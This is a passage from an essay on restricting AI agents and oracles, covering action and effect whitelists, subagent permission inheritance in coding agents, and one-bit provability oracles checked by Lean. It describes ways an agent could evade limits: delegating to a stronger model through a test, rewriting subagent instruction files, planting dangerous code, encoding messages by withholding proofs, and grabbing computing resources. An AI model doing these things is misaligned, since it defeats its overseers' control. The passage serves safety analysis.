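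None of these experiments tested whether an agent would delegate on its own initiative. They assumed an honest user and counted an attack as successful when an outsider's instruction led to a harmful action. If the plan written by CaMeL's privileged model included a call to a stronger optimizer through a permitted tool, the system would trust that call as part of the plan. Progent's stated scope excludes attacks that use only the permissions a task needs, and a programming task usually needs permission to write files and run tests. A suitable experiment would give an agent the three tools from the warehouse example, make a second model reachable from the test program, and count how often the agent used that model with and without each design.

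The designs could still help prevent delegation. CaMeL produces its plan before the agent reads any outside data, so a reviewer can search the plan for calls to other agents. With Progent, an organization can forbid a "start an agent" tool in a permanent rule that the language model can't override. Both measures apply to delegation through a listed tool, but neither would detect a model call inside an ordinary-looking test.

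### Whitelisting effects

A designer could try to catch that test by whitelisting effects instead of actions. The system would permit a few kinds of change and penalize all others. A cleaning robot, for example, might be free to make a dirty floor clean but be penalized for breaking a vase. For the delivery software, the permitted effects might be changes to the project's files and a new test report. An outside model starting work is neither, so the agent would be penalized whether it started the model through a test, an email or a built-in command.

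This addresses the weakness of the three-tool list, because the designers don't have to foresee every combination of actions. But the system has to notice each effect and classify it correctly. A classifier that registers only "a program ran" will permit too much, while one that has to register "a stronger optimizer ran" again requires a definition of a subagent, which nobody has managed to write. The whitelist also works through a penalty, which a large enough reward can outweigh, whereas a tool whitelist blocks the call before it runs.

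An effect whitelist can also give an agent an incentive to interfere with other people's actions. If a colleague is about to start an AI system and that change isn't on the list, the agent can avoid the penalty by stopping the colleague. Designers could penalize only changes that wouldn't have happened if the agent had done nothing, but then they would need to predict reliably what would have happened. Effect whitelists seem more promising for household robots, whose designers can list the ordinary changes in a kitchen, than for a very capable agent that may produce effects nobody has thought to classify.

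### Code that someone else runs later

The designers of the delivery agent could remove the "run tests" tool so that the agent can write code but not execute it. However, other people will eventually run the code, and many software projects have an automated pipeline that tests and releases every change. The pipeline may have the network connection and access keys that the agent lacks. Generated code is therefore a delayed action, and a whitelist that covers only the agent's immediate actions doesn't restrict it.

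Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe two ways a coding agent following a planted instruction could get around limits on its actions through the code it writes. If it can't download a malicious software package, it can add a reference to the package, which a developer may then install when the program fails to run. It can also write a dangerous web request into the code if it can't send the request itself. An agent could similarly write code that calls a stronger optimizer.

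Careful reading of the code would catch many such lines, but AI agents can now write code much faster than people can read it. In the 2026 rewrite of Bun, a set of tools for running JavaScript programs, 64 copies of Claude translated 535,496 lines from one programming language to another in about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. A person reading one line per second would need nearly 19 eight-hour days to read the original.

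Two adversarial reviews checked each change in the rewrite before it went in, and Claude then spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors that kept the new version from compiling. The instructions also barred the agents from running cargo, the new language's standard build tool, because it was slow. At that stage they were writing code they couldn't build, much like a delivery agent without its "run tests" tool. The restriction saved time but didn't affect what the code would do after release.

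Willison (2026) found signs of the new version of Bun inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and concluded that it was already running on millions of devices. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and that an early version of Claude Fable 5 did much of the rewrite. Claude therefore wrote much of the software that Claude Code runs on, and Claude Code checks Claude's tool calls. A whitelist is only as trustworthy as the program that enforces it, and an agent may now have written some of that program, though this doesn't suggest that anything is wrong with the code.

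Organizations can reduce the risk by running new code in a sandbox first and scanning it for connections to AI services. A scan will find an address written out in full, but it can miss one that the program assembles while running. Blocking the connection when the code runs is more reliable, though both the finished software and the agent that wrote it then have to stay under restrictions.

### Agents that can already start other agents

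Many current agents can start subagents with a standard tool, so they don't need a workaround. In Claude Code, the model decides when to hand a task to a subagent by comparing the task with a short description of each available subagent. According to Anthropic's documentation for developers building their own agents, Claude can start a general-purpose subagent even if the developer has defined none, unless a setting disables it. By contrast, Codex starts subagents only when the user explicitly asks, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*. By default, those subagents can't start others, and no more than six can be open at once.

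Codex and Claude Code both pass restrictions from parent agent to subagent. A Codex subagent inherits the current sandbox and any permissions the user has changed during the session. If it needs a new approval and nobody is available to give it, the action fails. According to Anthropic, a Claude Code subagent receives most of the parent's tools and all of its permission rules. If the user has switched off permission prompts for the main session, the subagent runs without them too, even if its own settings are stricter. If a background subagent asks for approval and the user grants it for the rest of the session, the approval also applies to the main agent.

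Inheritance generally prevents an agent from gaining new permissions by creating a subagent, but it doesn't limit how capable the subagent is. Claude can choose a subagent's model, so a session running on the small Haiku model could start a subagent on the much stronger Fable, unless an administrator has restricted the choice. This does no harm if the permitted actions are safe in any combination, but if the list has a gap, the stronger model is more likely to find it.

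According to the documentation, if designers leave the Agent tool off the list, Claude can't start subagents with that tool. But an agent that can still use the command line might be able to run the command that opens a new Claude Code session, unless another rule or the sandbox blocks it.

Listing the permitted types of subagent is less reliable. The list works for the main agent, but Claude Code ignores it inside a subagent, which may start any type if it has the Agent tool and hasn't reached the limit on nesting. The list also specifies only the names of types, while each type's instructions are in a text file. Claude Code picks up changes to that file within seconds, so an agent with permission to edit it can give a permitted type, such as "researcher", new instructions.

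Some developers give each subagent a different set of tools, so the one that reads outside web pages can't open internal files. *Building an internal agent*, an engineer's account of a company's in-house system, describes this arrangement, which the engineer expects to add friction more than security. The parent can still combine what its subagents return, as the coordinator did with the applicants' data.

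Applying one whitelist to the whole group avoids some of these problems. Shi and colleagues tested a single Progent policy on a coordinator and six specialized subagents, and it stopped more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Such a policy could also cover subagents created later, as long as their tool calls go through the same checking program. It wouldn't cover a model the agent started from inside a test, because that model would run on another company's computers and its calls wouldn't go through the checking program.

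## What strict limits cost in usefulness

Designers who keep finding gaps in a whitelist can keep narrowing it until the remaining output is hardly worth having. A short dialogue about an imagined "Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle" takes this process to its extreme. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, but Bob doubts that it would be much safer than other designs and worries about what it would give up.

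### From a chamber on the Moon to one bit

Bob compares the oracle with a "genie", an AI that acts in the world on request. He wants a powerful AI to be able to do something very large, such as protecting the world from more dangerous AIs. He thinks that if an oracle were only 0.01% safer than a genie, the added safety wouldn't make up for the lower chance of achieving this. Asking the oracle to write the code for a genie would restore the usefulness, but the code would be no easier to make safe.

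Alice answers each of Bob's further objections by narrowing the design:

1. She puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with a single radio link for its answers. Bob points out that the radio waves leaving the chamber depend on currents in the computer's transistors.
2. She runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware. Bob says it can still manipulate the person reading its answers.
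3. She won't tell it that humans exist. Bob thinks it could deduce a great deal from its own code.
4. She cuts each answer to a few bits and controls its timing. Bob asks what anyone could do with so little.
5. She would ask which of two policies is better for getting the world out of danger from AI. Bob replies that the AI might pick the one that leads to a hostile AI with which it can coordinate.
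6. She asks only for proofs of theorems chosen in advance, written in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a standard set of axioms for mathematics. A verifier reads the proof and outputs 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys the verifier.

Bob agrees that the last design might actually work, but says that it is now useless.

The fifth and sixth designs both produce one bit, but the AI has much less control over it in the sixth. If ZF is consistent and the verifier works, no proof of a false theorem will pass, so the AI can't turn a 0 into a 1. It can still turn a 1 into a 0 by withholding a proof. As with the stock picks, a satisficer can use this to encode information if the operators use the design repeatedly. Suppose they submit 100 theorems, and the AI can prove them all but is satisfied with 90. It can leave out any ten or fewer, in about 1.9 × 10¹³ ways, so the pattern of successes can carry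 about 44 bits.

Alice's example of a useful question is whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable. Bob asks how that would save the world. He works on the mathematics of AI safety at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and says that his colleagues spend most of their time thinking up theorems, not proving them. Once they know exactly which theorem they want, they almost always find out within a week whether it is true. The oracle would put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but it might put his own ahead by only a month.

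So Alice suggests letting the AI propose theorems too, such as one describing an agent whose successors keep its properties. Bob objects that this again lets the AI output a lot of information and gives it many ways to influence how people design future AI. A theorem that outlines an AI design conveys far more than one bit. The verifier wouldn't help, because it checks only that the theorem follows from the axioms. A design could provably pass its goal on to every successor even if that goal were disastrous. If people built it because the proof was valid, the oracle would have delegated to a stronger optimizer by giving them a true theorem.

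### The Riemann hypothesis as a test case

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about how prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of an argument. Two organizations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later, in a statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), people using AI have solved hundreds of long-standing mathematical problems since September.

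Alice was therefore right that such a system could do a lot for mathematics. Bob had mostly granted this, but by "useless" he meant useless for preventing a catastrophe, and proving a theorem about prime numbers doesn't prevent one. His remark that the hard part is thinking up theorems now applies beyond his colleagues. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* argues that when AI can produce proofs in bulk, the scarce skill is judging which questions and answers matter.

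Alpöge released much more than a single bit. If the result had come from Alice's oracle, mathematicians would have received only a 1. That would still have been valuable, because many other results depend on the Riemann hypothesis being true, and the bit would have settled that condition for all of them.

With only a one-bit answer, mathematicians would have missed what many of them wanted most. Almost nobody had doubted the hypothesis, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, quoted in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026), said that people really wanted to know why it was true. So far the full proof hasn't given them much more than the one-bit answer would have. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* quotes Alpöge calling his attempt at an English version, which ran to more than 250,000 pages, an "unreadable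 travesty of slop". The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, saying that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from the work. But people can study and simplify the code, as Alpöge expects them to, which they couldn't do with a one-bit answer.

People can study a readable proof for new ideas, but doing so exposes them to text written by an untrusted AI. Even at ten characters a line, 17 million lines contain 170 million characters, and the AI could have chosen most of them for its own purposes while keeping the proof valid. This is a reason for caution with a much more capable system, but nothing suggests that the Riemann proof contains a hidden message.

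Checking only theorems chosen in advance also means losing any other results the AI finds. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis when asked, but had found a different new result along the way. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described it as AI's first major advance on the distribution of prime numbers. Alice's oracle would have output 0, and the operators would never have learned of the new result.

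### How far the verifier can be trusted

The argument for a one-bit output assumes that the AI can't deceive the verifier. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks proofs. Any program may have bugs, so people have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

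It is easier to guard against accidental bugs than against a prover that is looking for bugs to exploit. In a December 2025 discussion in the Lean community, one member recalled that when someone proposed a blockchain of verified Lean proofs, others quickly thought of ways to cheat it. The member was confident in Lean's main library, which people had scrutinized, but regretted that nobody could give the same guarantee against an adversary.

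The checks on the Riemann proof were much closer to what Alice would need. The two organizations used several independent checkers. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The organizations also ran the checks on an inert copy, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

These checks were possible because the proof was available to anyone who wanted to test it. If the operators of a sealed oracle destroyed the proof after one check and later found a bug in the verifier, they could not check the proof again. They could reduce this risk by putting several verifiers in the box and releasing a 1 only if all of them accepted the proof.

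Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it does. Suppose a file defines Riemann's function incorrectly, so that it has no zeros in the region of interest. The statement "every zero in this region lies on the critical line" would then be trivially true, and every checker would accept it. The certificate for Alpöge's work covers the statement as well as the proof.

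### Longer answers from an interactive proof

Operators could get more than a yes or no from a boxed AI by asking a series of questions, each with only one provably correct answer. For some questions a single message is enough. If the operators ask whether any circuit meets a certain specification, the AI can prove that one does by submitting it to the verifier. It can't prove in this way that no such circuit exists, because one failed circuit doesn't show that all others fail.

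An interactive proof can handle many questions of this second kind. The AI acts as a prover that may be powerful and dishonest, and a simple verifier questions it using random choices that the prover can't see. In a standard illustration, the verifier is color-blind and the prover says that one of two balls is red and the other green. The verifier hides the balls, chooses at random whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. If the balls differ in color, the prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same color, it can only guess, and its chance of being right 20 times in a row is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million.

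A central theorem in the theory of computation, IP = PSPACE, shows that this method covers exactly the problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. These include perfect play in generalized versions of many board games.

The operators can then extract a complete design one bit at a time. They first find the length of the shortest circuit that meets the specification, then ask whether any such circuit of that length starts with 0. If so, they ask whether one starts with 00, and if not, whether one starts with 10. Repeating this for each bit gives them the first valid circuit of that length in alphabetical order. A design of 1,000 bytes takes about 8,000 questions, as many as the malicious user needed to get a program out of a yes-or-no oracle. The specification determines every bit of the design, so the system can't choose any of them as the oracle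 could.

The AI can still refuse to prove something, and it might do so to steer the operators toward other questions. The operators could respond by planning their questions in advance, but they would lose some flexibility. It is also unclear how much extra computing the AI would need to take part in a long exchange.

A unique answer may also be unsafe to use. Suppose the operators ask for the smallest program that scores at least 95% on a test of AI research. The boxed AI can't influence which program that is, but the program could be a stronger optimizer that behaves in ways nobody specified outside the test. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Yudkowsky's related view that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI.

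### Answers that come with a proof

Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, apply the same idea to everyday decisions. In their system of "proof-carrying output", an AI returns an answer together with a proof that the answer follows published rules. A named authority, such as a tax office, publishes a test φ that a computer can always complete. For signed inputs x and an AI's output y, the output complies if

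φ(x, y) = 1.

Independent software checks the proof before anyone acts on the answer. The user also records a cryptographic commitment to the question, rules, answer, proof, software version and time in a ledger that nobody can edit afterwards. If an auditor later asks about the decision, the user reveals the proof, and the ledger shows the proof existed before the decision took effect.

Avni and colleagues built working versions of these proofs for calculating tax, checking that a self-driving car follows rules, and making recommendations more transparent. How much the proofs restrict the AI depends on the rules. If the tax is 20% of all income above $10,000 and the signed documents show an income of $50,000, the only compliant answer is $8,000. But a car can usually keep a safe distance and stay under the speed limit in many ways, and the proof shows only that the AI picked a compliant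 option, not why it picked that one.

In the warehouse example, φ could require the output to be a delivery schedule in a fixed format, with every parcel on a truck and no driver working more than eight hours. "Build a stronger planner" would then fail the test because it isn't a schedule. "Consult supplier 7", which was hard to recognize as delegation when it appeared on a menu, might fail for the same reason. The agent could still choose among the schedules that pass, and use that choice to send a message.

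### Which tasks allow an exact check

Lean's creator told The Peterman Post that people can use Lean to verify any program property they can express in mathematics. Tasks whose requirements can be expressed this way include designing a chip to a specification, finding certain software vulnerabilities and producing a schedule that satisfies a list of constraints.

Most of what the operators in earlier examples wanted to know, such as whether a medical treatment will work in patients or which research project deserves funding, cannot be expressed as a formula. Avni and colleagues limit their method to rules that a computer can check in a bounded number of steps, which excludes free-form prose. They also treat the accuracy of the inputs and the correctness of the rules as separate problems. A checker can confirm that a schedule delivers nine parcels on time according to a traffic forecast, but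 not that the forecast is right.

Even in mathematics, formal proofs used to take too much work for routine use. The "de Bruijn factor" is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, suggests that this factor is probably very large in computational complexity, which would explain why people have formalized few theorems there. Earlier formal proofs of major results needed teams of volunteers, but AI has greatly reduced the work. According to *Navier-Stokes*, a Portuguese-language report, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and another 17 to formalize and check the solution in Lean. Deciding what the formal statement should be still takes a lot of work.

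### A contest for good questions

Many useful questions have no formal statement, and people have also looked for safe ways to ask them. Armstrong's *Contest* (2019) offered $1,000 for questions to put to a counterfactual oracle, which earns its reward only when nobody reads the answer, or to a low-bandwidth oracle, which picks from a short list. Armstrong acknowledged that, in exchange for safety, both designs rule out most questions and any discussion to clarify terms. One of Armstrong's examples was choosing which of a million AI safety projects to fund, a list too long for anyone to check.

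The entries included several clever ways round the limits:

- **Forum posts.** The oracle predicts the best posts that would appear on an AI safety forum if nobody saw its answer, so researchers get their own future work early.
- **A message from next week.** The operators promise that if the answer is erased, they will spend a week learning what they can and then write the most useful message possible to their past selves. The oracle predicts that message, which might contain scientific results or the locations of disasters.
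- **A committee.** The oracle predicts what action a group of people would recommend, and a machine then carries it out.

According to Armstrong's *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* (2020), the best questions for the counterfactual oracle automated or sped up difficult human work. This is useful, because the oracle can predict a forum post containing a theorem that nobody has thought of yet. But its value comes from getting human work sooner, so it is little help with problems that people wouldn't have solved anyway.

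These questions need long answers, which bring back the dangers of a rich output. The entrant who proposed the message from next week also warned that if a hostile AI took over during the week after an erasure, it would write the message, and an accurate oracle would deliver it to people in the present. The risk grows if each message passes on another from a week later, since 52 such steps reach a year ahead. The entrant later concluded that people could prevent such chains by pausing all oracle use after every erasure, for a week if the erased answer predicted a week ahead. A hostile AI could still send a message back one week.

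The committee entry, "Superintelligent Agents", drops the restriction altogether. Its oracle still only makes predictions, but the complete system acts in the world, and the entry notes that removing the human from the loop lets the system act faster.

### Tools against agents

Restricted systems are also slower, which is part of the economic argument against them. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that AIs limited to giving answers would lose out to agents, because agents don't have to wait for a person to carry out each step and can become more capable by deciding what to compute, which data to collect and which experiment to try next. The delay alone can be decisive. A task of 1,000 one-second steps takes an agent about 17 minutes, but about 17 hours if a person spends a minute approving each step.

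Many tasks don't need a general agent. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, distinguish an all-purpose oracle from a "domain-specific" one, such as a computer algebra system that solves equations. They expected such systems to become quite powerful, and proposed connecting them to theorem provers to certify their answers. A delivery company may need only a program that compares routes. But Sarma and Hay warn that a larger AI could exploit flaws in a narrow system to mislead its users, so a tool that is safe alone may not be safe as part of an agent.

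Software development in 2026 mostly supports Gwern's argument. Coding agents now work for long stretches without waiting for a person, and nobody could have approved each step of the Bun rewrite. Restrictions can also measurably reduce performance, as when task success dropped under CaMeL. Companies that accept these limitations have to compete with others that don't.

Narrow systems have had successes too. According to The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026), a team led by Anima Anandkumar at Caltech solved a simplified form of the Navier–Stokes equations with a neural network built around the laws of physics, rather than a general model like ChatGPT or Claude. People had to design that network for the problem, so it is harder to reuse than an agent.

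OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result falls between the two sides. Its thousands of agents could divide up the work and decide what to try, which is Gwern's second advantage, but they produced a proof that software could check. A provability oracle could in principle contain a similar group of agents, since the limit applies only to its output. A strict limit on output therefore need not make a system much less capable of proving theorems, but people lose whatever they would have learned from reading the proof.

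Such an oracle would also need a secure sandbox, because a one-bit output doesn't limit the resources an AI might seek. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes a scenario from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware. The verifier could not prevent this, because the AI would try to get the hardware before it had a proof to submit.
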